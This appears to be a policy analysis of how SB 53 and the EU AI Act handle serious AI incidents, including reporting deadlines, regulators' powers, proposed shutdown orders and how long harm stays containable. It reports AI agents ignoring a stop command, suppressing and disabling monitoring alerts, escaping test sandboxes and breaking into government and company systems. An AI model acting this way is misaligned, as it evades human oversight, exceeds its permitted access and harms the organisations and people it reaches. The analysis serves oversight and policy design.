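Suppose an agent controlling a water plant ignores an operator's command to stop and orders a dangerous dose of chlorine, but the water stays safe because the dosing pump is out for repair. This looks like a loss of control, but SB 53 doesn't require a report because no one was injured. The Code's reporting deadlines don't apply either, because the event is a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

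A near miss can still require a signatory to reassess its risk management or update its Model Report. Data on related near misses also belongs in a serious incident report, though not in the initial version. The AI Office might therefore first learn of the chlorine order several weeks after a similar failure poisoned people at another plant.

A developer can voluntarily tell Cal OES about a near miss. But SB 53's exemption from the public records law covers reports of critical safety incidents, and a near miss isn't one. Unless another exemption applied, a journalist might be able to obtain the report, which gives the developer a reason not to file it.

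### The case for reporting before harm

Gomez and colleagues tested whether escalation criteria, the rules for deciding which incidents to pass on to a higher authority, catch the incidents they should. They built a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied it to ten incidents in a tabletop-style exercise. For each incident, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which criterion, and on what evidence at different points in time. They then changed some facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the answer changed. The framework escalated five incidents, classed two as worth an alert and discarded three.

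Their finding that both laws mostly require reporting only after harm is confirmed comes from reading the laws, and the texts support it. They misquote the wording on property damage, but the correct wording is stricter, so the mistake doesn't weaken the finding. The stress test, which applied their own framework, is weaker evidence for any particular set of criteria because it covers only ten incidents and, as they acknowledge, other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

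Their argument for earlier reporting starts from who can see what. A developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but have no view of the harm, which happens outside its systems. The people who see the harm may have no idea that a stolen model was involved. A rule that waits for the developer to connect the two may wait forever. Gomez and colleagues would therefore require escalation before harm when three conditions hold together:

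1. The time in which anyone can intervene is short.
2. Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
3. No single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

Their precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify the organisation of any smallpox case without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Their own framework treats weapons assistance, weight exfiltration and loss of developer control the same way.

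The theft of a highly capable model's weights fits these conditions best. The developer can see the theft but not how the weights are used afterward, and the chance of stopping the thief shrinks as copies spread. The nerve agent case clearly meets the third condition, but whether it meets the second depends on who the user was and what he could do, which the developer may not know. The chlorine case doesn't fit, because the immediate danger has passed. The reason to report it is to prevent the same failure at another plant, which doesn't depend on the three conditions.

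The framework therefore has a separate criterion for near misses, which leads to an alert. In one test incident, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens. The incident did little damage, but it counted as an alert because an attacker with the same access could have done a great deal.

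Requiring a report only after harm has occurred also fits badly with the EU's aim of detecting risks early. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as one purpose of Article 73, which relies on the same definition of a serious incident. A report of one death can still give early warning of others, but a report of stolen weights could arrive before anyone dies.

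Earlier triggers would still miss harm that builds up gradually. SB 53 counts the casualties and damage from "a single incident", and neither law combines small harms to meet a threshold. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They propose that developers track the rate of such harms and report when it rises above an agreed tolerance, as financial firms do with fraud losses. The AI Act can already cover individual cases, such as when a chatbot's responses contribute to a psychotic episode that puts a user in hospital. SB 53 generally doesn't cover these cases, because a chatbot can worsen a user's illness without escaping anyone's control.

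### Would earlier reporting overwhelm the regulator?

The main practical objection to making more events reportable is that a small office can't handle many more reports and could miss a serious one among the trivial ones. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer, but not those from the public, so each new category of reportable event would add compulsory work.

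The AI Office has limited capacity too. When the Commission published the Code, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the office had few staff and that urgent deadlines took up their time. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

But few developers would have to file reports. The same experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 providers each reported one extra event a month, the AI Office would receive 180 more reports a year, or three or four a week. Anthropic's search of its test logs found only three break-ins at outside organisations, which suggests that a narrow trigger for such events would produce few reports, at least from that company.

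A general duty to report near misses could produce far more reports. A dangerous request blocked by a safety filter could count as a near miss, and a popular model may receive such requests constantly. That volume is a good reason not to require a report of every near miss, but it is a poor argument against reporting stolen weights, because thefts should be rare and any developer would already treat one as an emergency.

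It isn't clear whether concern for Cal OES's workload influenced SB 53's narrow wording. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to explain its late amendments, he said he couldn't recall the details.

A more troubling objection to wider triggers is that developers who must report whatever they find have a reason not to look very hard. Wider triggers would work better alongside a duty to monitor.

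### OpenAI's proposed amendment

The amendment that OpenAI proposed in August 2026 would require developers to monitor for "potential serious incidents". Engadget reports that OpenAI meant conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

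The word "could" means that developers would have to look for dangerous conduct before anyone had lost data. But the passage that Engadget quotes would require them to monitor for such conduct and doesn't expressly require them to report it. If legislators added the monitoring duty without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer that saw its model break into another company would have to report it to Cal OES only if the break-in injured someone, caused catastrophic damage or met the test for deception. To close that gap, legislators would have to make the break-in itself a critical safety incident. Even then, weapons assistance and the theft of model weights would be reportable only after they had caused harm.

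Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But in its annual review, the Department of Technology only has to consider which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents developers must report.

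## What officials can do once they are told

Cal OES must review every incident report developers send it, but SB 53 doesn't let the office order a developer to do anything in response. The EU's AI Office can demand information, test a model and require its provider to take it off the market. Neither law sets a deadline for officials to review a report or begin acting on it.

### How Cal OES handles a report

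Developers must include four items in a report, such as the date of the incident and why it qualifies, but they don't have to name the model, say whether the incident is still going on, or give a contact at the company. Most would presumably do so anyway, and an official could always ask, though SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to compel an answer.

SB 53 doesn't define the review or set a deadline for it, so Cal OES will have to decide which reports need attention first. Ziosi and colleagues count how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

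Cal OES or the Attorney General may then pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but neither has to. If they share it, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

This list of recipients leaves out several parties that might be best placed to limit the harm, such as a company whose network the model has entered or a rival developer whose models have the same weakness. SB 53 doesn't forbid Cal OES from warning them, and an emergency office would probably call a hospital in danger. But SB 53 doesn't require it to warn them, and officials worried about trade secrets may hesitate.

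The public may hear nothing at this stage, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with the state's rule that hacked companies must disclose data breaches. Some secrecy makes sense, because a report may describe an unfixed security flaw and developers would probably write less if competitors could read it.

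From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly anonymised and aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 covers few companies, so if Cal OES reviewed only one or two incidents, it would struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies were involved.

Legislative staff wrote in an analysis for the California State Assembly that the mechanism would ensure that severe events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". SB 53 provides for tracking, but it leaves the developer to address the event unless another law allows an official to step in.

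### No power to stop a model

SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to order a model stopped. Its section on incidents covers reporting, review, transmission and the yearly summary, and its enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. Mission Local reports that SB 53 left out the kill switch that SB 1047 would have required companies to maintain.

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty is for breaking the law's rules, such as by failing to report or by ignoring a published safety framework, and a dangerous incident isn't in itself a violation. A developer that reports an incident on day 15 owes nothing under SB 53 unless it broke another rule in the law.

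To stop a model, the state would have to go to court under a different law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents in which its agents acted without authorisation. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and wants a judge to order the company to change them and give up the profits they generated. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that Bonta also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53.

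These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the basis of the suit. Its spokesperson told NPR that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the breach. Courts can issue temporary orders much faster in an emergency, but the state would first need evidence, which Bonta's office says it has had trouble getting. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the subpoena he issued in the autumn as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that when he sued, his office was still complaining that OpenAI hadn't answered detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged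 constructively.

The investigation has nevertheless produced information that might never have come out under SB 53, since losing control of an agent isn't alone reportable under that law. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office exercises the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. These powers become more intrusive from one article of the AI Act to the next. Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to check its compliance. Each request must state its purpose and set a period for the reply, but the Act doesn't specify how long. Before requesting information, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue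 with the provider.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert about a particular risk.

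Article 93 then allows the Commission to require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, the Commission could order a recall without first evaluating the model, but would need an evaluation to require the less drastic step of reducing a systemic risk. A court would probably want solid evidence before upholding a recall, because EU measures must be proportionate. If the provider offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make those binding instead and close the matter.

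The Commission can't switch off a model itself, so it has to ask the provider. If the provider refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that fails to report an incident, gives misleading answers or denies access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the most California can seek for one violation. But before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and a provider willing to risk the fine could keep the model running in the meantime.

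For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities seven days from notification to take appropriate measures. The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to act on a report about a model.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product surveillance, including at least ten working days to be heard before an authority imposes a measure. In the French version of the hospital example, the first report is due on 4 March, so an ordinary hearing would last until at least 18 March. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. An authority trying to contain an incident through these powers would almost certainly have to rely on that exception.

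Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model also assumes that it has reached the market. If an incident involves a model still in testing, the developer could argue that there is nothing to withdraw.

### What a recall can reach

Customers use a model such as the one behind ChatGPT over the internet, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. To recall such a model, the developer cuts off access. If a cloud company hosts a separate copy under contract, the developer has to get that copy switched off too. The developer can also take narrower steps, such as blocking only European customers, moving everyone back to an older version, or preventing the model from running code. None of these steps undoes what the model has already done elsewhere, such as leaving malicious code on another company's server.

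If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can delete its own files, ask hosting platforms to delete theirs, and warn the users it knows about. But it can't delete the copies on downloaders' machines, some of which may have been modified and shared under other names.

The AI Act defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure *aiming* to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable their use. If the same definition applies to models, a provider could fully carry out a recall while thousands of working copies remained in use. The Commission could still stop new downloads from the official source, which would be worth doing if the model had just been released.

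### What is known about reports so far

Cal OES doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the reporting portal, gave no count in May 2026, and the official who testified in August didn't identify any reports when legislators asked. Reports are confidential, so Cal OES may have received some without disclosing them. The first yearly summary should at least show whether Cal OES has reviewed any incidents.

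OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint against the company. If this met SB 53's test for deception, OpenAI had to report it even though nobody had been hurt. Whether OpenAI filed a report isn't public.

The AI Office doesn't seem to have published a count either, and the AI Act doesn't require a yearly summary of incidents involving general-purpose models. The Commission made requests for information in August 2026, the month its powers took effect. These requests are its mildest tool and don't imply that a provider has broken the law. The Commission has not announced restricting, withdrawing or recalling any model.

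### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to advise on how companies and the state could ensure that a dangerous model could be shut down before it caused more harm. It also directed state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws, which set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent bodies that assess AI models.

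The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the experts and Cal OES. Newsom presented it on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main proposals, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, verified containment protocols, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of these proposals has the force of law.

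The ordinary reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that developers would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53's existing 24-hour rule doesn't cover threats only to property.

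The developer would still be responsible for acting first to contain an incident. Al Bayan reports that each developer would have to plan with its cloud providers how to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access to its models. Independent technical bodies would regularly test these plans and check whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state would step in only if a grave danger arose and the developer couldn't or wouldn't act.

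UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes how an order would work. To issue one, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force during judicial review, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Cal OES would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

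This would reverse the present position, in which a developer can keep running a model until the state persuades a judge to intervene. But officials couldn't find compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe in a report containing only the four items SB 53 requires, so the proposed shutdown power would depend on fuller reports as well as faster ones. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, seems to agree. He told CalMatters that he would work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

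No bill had followed when Newsom released the report. Legislators could introduce one from 7 December, when they were due to return to Sacramento.

### Objections to the proposals

Early industry reaction was mild. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report for moving the debate forward on issues such as independent evaluation, but he didn't endorse the shutdown power in the comments CalMatters published. Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 before he joined Anthropic.

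Companies will probably return to the arguments they made against SB 53. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, recounts that OpenAI warned legislators against creating "the CEQA of AI innovation". Critics blame CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, for years of litigation over new housing. A shutdown order would invite litigation too, and a wrong one could cost a developer and its customers a great deal before a court lifted it. A hospital that relied on the model would also lose access to it. The duty to choose the least restrictive measure partly addresses these concerns, since officials might disable a model's agents without cutting off all its users.

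A policy analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". The criticism fairly describes the law's penalties for late reports, but it is a poor argument against a shutdown power, because officials could use that power only when they had evidence of danger.

Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that governments risk entrenching policies that don't work if they respond too early. They still want California to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents, which the state could do without adopting the shutdown power.

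The state's report acknowledges that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. California would also struggle to enforce an order against a developer abroad with no business in the state. The power would therefore work best against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco and keep their most capable models on computers they control.

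Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the summer's attacks that he didn't regret his opposition and still preferred federal regulation. According to CBS News, President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The federal government could therefore challenge a California shutdown law before any official had used it.

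## How long an AI harm can still be contained

Even a shutdown order that takes effect immediately prevents nothing if the harm is already complete. That depends on how fast the harm spreads and how long someone takes to notice it. In several incidents in 2026, developers took weeks or months to learn that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and no reporting deadline was running during that time.

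### Detecting, containing, repairing and recalling

In one of the three incidents that Anthropic found in its test logs in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. The model was attempting a hacking exercise, and Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

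PyPI's automated security systems then removed the package. This contained part of the incident, since nobody else could install it, but Anthropic detected the incident only later, when it reviewed its logs. The model had meanwhile taken credentials from a security company whose scanner ran the package and used them to get into more of that company's systems. Removing the package didn't make those credentials safe again. Replacing them and checking what the model had reached count as repair rather than containment.

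Mythos 5 was running on computers set aside for the tests, so Anthropic didn't need to recall it. But neither Anthropic nor PyPI could delete the package from machines that had already downloaded it, just as a developer can't delete model weights that others have downloaded.

Gomez and colleagues make a similar distinction. To assess whether a harm is irreversible, they ask separately whether anyone can contain it, restore control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state. For example, a hospital might rebuild every server after an attack in which patients died.

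A late report can still help with repair. The security company needed to replace its stolen credentials whether it heard about the theft after a day or three months, although a longer delay gives anyone else who obtains the credentials more time to use them.

### The timing condition

Official action can reduce the harm from an incident only if:

**detection lag + time to recognise the event as reportable + time to report + official response time < containment window**

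The containment window opens when the incident starts and closes when action can no longer reduce its harm. If the incident is detected after the window closes, even a requirement to report it immediately comes too late to reduce the harm.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that officials will achieve anything. They also need powers to act, and Cal OES has few under SB 53.

The developer's own action has to meet a simpler condition:

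**detection lag + shutdown time < containment window**

An engineer can stop a model without first deciding whether the event meets a legal definition, and doing so usually takes much less time than writing a report and waiting for an official to read it. Reporting to officials therefore matters most when the developer can't stop the harm alone or doesn't want to. For example, the harm may have moved to machines the developer doesn't control, or the people at risk may need a warning that only a public authority can send to all of them.

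Most harm accrues gradually, so acting late can still prevent part of it. If an incident does the same damage every day for 30 days, stopping it at the end of day 2 prevents 93% of the damage, and stopping it at the end of day 16 prevents 47%. If the total damage instead doubles every day, stopping the incident one day sooner halves the total. A faster report therefore helps most when harm is growing quickly, provided it still arrives in time.

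### A case where a 24-hour report helps

In an invented example, an agent escapes its developer's control and inserts faulty code into an update for software that 100 hospitals use. Ten hospitals install the update each day, so all 100 will have it after ten days. The update has already injured a patient at one hospital and could soon injure others, which makes this a critical safety incident under SB 53 and triggers the 24-hour rule.

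The developer detects the incident after 12 hours and takes another 6 to recognise that it must file a report. It switches off the agent at once, but this does not affect the update. Once officials have the report, they need 18 hours to check it and warn every hospital. These steps take 36 hours, not counting the time the developer takes to submit the report.

If the developer uses the full 24 hours, the warning goes out 2.5 days after the incident began. By then 25 hospitals have installed the update, and the other 75 can avoid it. With a five-day deadline, the warning would come after 6.5 days, and 35 hospitals could still avoid the update. With a 15-day deadline, it would come after 16.5 days, when all 100 hospitals had installed it.

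A phone call to the software's supplier might work better than any of these. If the developer called as soon as it recognised the danger, at hour 18, and the supplier withdrew the update two hours later, only about eight hospitals would have installed it. But this depends on the supplier answering. On 27 July, Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations its models had broken into, and it had reached only two of them when it published its account three days later. An authority that can find the right person, or warn the hospitals directly, is a useful second route.

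### Misuse of a hosted model

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can block a user's account within minutes of deciding to. Blocking the account can prevent only the harm the user would have gone on to do with the model.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group AI Forensics that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing about 6,700 fake images of non-consenting people per hour at the peak of an incident. A full day at that rate would produce around 160,000 images, though a peak rate is unlikely to last all day. Stopping the model prevents new images but doesn't remove those already in circulation. Many of the Grok images appeared publicly on X, so officials didn't need a report to learn about them, and the delay that mattered was how long the company and the authorities took to respond.

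Hidden misuse takes longer to contain. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had detected an espionage campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models. Anthropic spent the ten days after detection working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts and warning victims as it found them. The attackers could have continued through accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet identified, so blocking one account quickly may not contain a campaign.

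Sometimes misuse ends before anyone can block it. A user who asks for help with a weapon may get an answer in one conversation and never return. Closing the account then does very little, but the police may still have time to find the user before he acts on the answer. They could have days or months (both figures are illustrative), and an alert sent in 24 hours could be far more useful to them than one sent in 15 days. SB 53 doesn't require a report on either deadline until the answer has contributed to harm.

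### An agent on other people's systems

Human criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine to others, according to CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report*. The fastest "breakout time", as this interval is called, was 51 seconds. A defender who wants to keep an intruder on one machine therefore usually has less than an hour, which is too short for a government to receive a report and respond.

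The known intrusions by AI agents in tests lasted longer. In a later assessment that added a fourth incident, Anthropic found that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone watching the logs live could have stopped most of that work, but by the following week it was too late to stop any of it. Even if a developer had detected a 34-hour run after two hours, a report sent 24 hours later would have left officials only eight hours to respond, while the developer could have ended the run itself.

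An intrusion by an AI agent can remain dangerous after the agent stops. Stolen passwords work until somebody changes them, and other attackers can use the same security flaw until somebody fixes it. The containment window for these harms can last for months, so a report to the affected organisation is worth sending even if the agent stopped long ago.

### Copied or published weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. The files spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also supply it to others, so removing one copy left the rest available. By 10 March, a programmer had published software that could run the model on a laptop. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall the copies on private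 computers.

If the Code's five-day deadline had existed and Meta had learned of the leak the same day, its report would have been due on 8 March, when the weights had already been circulating publicly for five days. A report within 24 hours would have made little difference to recovering them, because it was probably too late to get every copy back within hours of the link appearing. That estimate is illustrative, since nobody knows when there were too many copies to trace.

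A theft could leave more time for containment if the thief keeps the files private. A developer that notices an unusual transfer may be able to stop it before it finishes. After the transfer, the police might seize the thief's computers before he shares the files. How long they have depends on the thief, and an estimate such as "a few days" would be a guess.

Even when stolen model weights can't be recovered, people can still limit how the copies are used. The most capable models need a lot of specialised hardware to run, and a thief who rents it depends on a cloud company that could close the account. Likely targets can strengthen their defences against attacks that the model makes easier. A report to the AI Office within five days could help with both, if the office warned cloud companies and likely targets. Cal OES might hear about the theft only after someone had used the weights to injure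 people.

If a developer publishes weights deliberately, the last certain chance to keep them contained is before publication, which neither reporting deadline covers.

### An infrastructure failure that spreads

The Slammer worm, a self-copying program that spread across the internet on 25 January 2003, shows how little time there can be to contain harm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A 24-hour reporting deadline is 144 times as long. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier that would have helped, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

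Slammer wasn't an AI system, and a future AI-driven attack might not spread the same way. But if one did spread that fast, officials would have only minutes to respond, even if it were detected and reported instantly.

Some failures start slowly before they speed up. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't notice. Power lines began to fail at 3:05 p.m. An uncontrolled cascade of failures started shortly before 4:06 p.m. and was largely over by 4:13 p.m., leaving about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. The official US-Canada task force concluded in 2004 that the operators could have prevented the cascade by cutting power to part of the Cleveland and Akron area.

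The operators therefore had about an hour to prevent the blackout, and they missed that chance because they didn't know anything was wrong. A report the next morning would have been too late to prevent it, but could have helped with restoring power, which took up to four days in some places. If an AI agent caused a similar failure, its developer would have at most an hour to notice and stop it.

### A biological release

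People who catch an infection usually fall ill days later, and their doctors may take even longer to realize that an outbreak was deliberate. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately infected restaurant customers, and 751 people fell ill. Investigators confirmed the cause only about a year later, through a criminal inquiry (Török et al., *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1997).

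If someone used an AI model to prepare a biological attack, the model's developer might have evidence that doctors don't. A suspicious conversation in the developer's logs could point to the attack before anyone falls ill, or help doctors decide what to test for afterwards. In either case, hospitals and public health agencies are the ones who can contain the outbreak, and switching off the model won't help patients who are already infected.

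Suppose the disease is contagious and total cases double every five days. If a developer reports after 15 days instead of one, the total grows about sevenfold in the extra 14 days. If the disease doesn't pass between people, the release determines how many are exposed, and an early report helps only if treatment still works.

This is perhaps the clearest use for a 24-hour deadline. Officials can have enough time to act, they have tools the developer lacks, and each day of delay matters. But the developer has to spot the relevant conversation first. If it searches its logs only after doctors have identified an attack, public health authorities will already know most of what they could learn from an urgent alert.

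### How long detection took in 2026

The table gives the known dates for four disclosures by three companies. The Australian dates are in local time. An empty cell means the sources give no date, though the company may still have told someone.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to government | Publication | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 days |
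| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | | 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | | September | 6 to 8 months |
| Google, Gemini | May | July | | September | 1 to 3 months |

The Medicare portal breach has the best-documented timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it broke in and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or retained any access.

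OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates the discovery to 11 August, which may again be due to time zones. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the delay was 83 days, with 54 before the documented discovery and 29 after it.

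OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because an agent's intrusion can involve a long series of steps and tools (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*) and so takes more work to reconstruct than a single harmful answer. But OpenAI could have warned the agency while checking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and doesn't appear to have mentioned the breach, writes Hashim (2026) in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*.

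The official response was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which attracted hoaxes and was read once a day. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, began checking the vulnerability on Monday 14 September, and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

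### A case no deadline could have helped

The agent's access to the Medicare portal appears to have lasted about an hour, and OpenAI documented it 54 days later. Even if OpenAI had recognised the intrusion's significance and reported it as soon as it documented it, and officials had responded instantly, they would have been more than seven weeks too late to stop the access.

If the clock had started on 12 August, a 24-hour deadline would have required a report by 13 August, 55 days after the breach, and a 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August, 69 days after it. These dates show only the effect of the deadlines' length, because neither a Californian nor an EU reporting duty clearly covered a breach in Australia that injured nobody.

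An earlier report would still have been worthwhile, because the vulnerability stayed open. Services Australia was already strengthening the portal's security four days after OpenAI emailed it. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 13 August, the agency could probably have fixed the vulnerability about four weeks sooner. It isn't known whether anyone else used it in the meantime.

OpenAI also couldn't count on the victim to raise the alarm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed its models' intrusions either.

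### Months to find, days to report

Almost all of Anthropic's delay was in detecting the incidents. It began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had found all three incidents by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. If a five-day deadline had run from discovery, Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report that incident, about three months after it happened.

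The review also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the logs because there were so many, and the agent overlooked a set of tests with internet access, which included the break-in. The company noticed these tests in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

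After a lag that long, the evidence may be gone. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that built up slowly. Anthropic's tests weren't high-risk systems under the Act, but a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost its records of a January break-in before August.

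Less is public about Google's incident. Hashim reports that Google's models hacked other companies in May and that Google discovered this in July, but disclosed nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it in mid-September. The hacks therefore became public at least six weeks after Google discovered them.

### A small and self-reported sample

Four disclosures from three companies can't establish a typical detection lag. OpenAI and Anthropic found their incidents by searching old logs, which mostly turns up incidents that nobody caught at the time. A developer that stopped an agent within a minute may never have published anything, so the lags in the table may be longer than average.

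The bias could also run the other way, since no table can include incidents that nobody has discovered. More were still coming to light that autumn. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to several Australian government websites (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) lists four affected agencies. Four days after the apology, the company disclosed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Hashim also describes evidence from the research organisation Transluce that OpenAI agents had been trying to hack websites since 6 March, and perhaps still were on 16 September.

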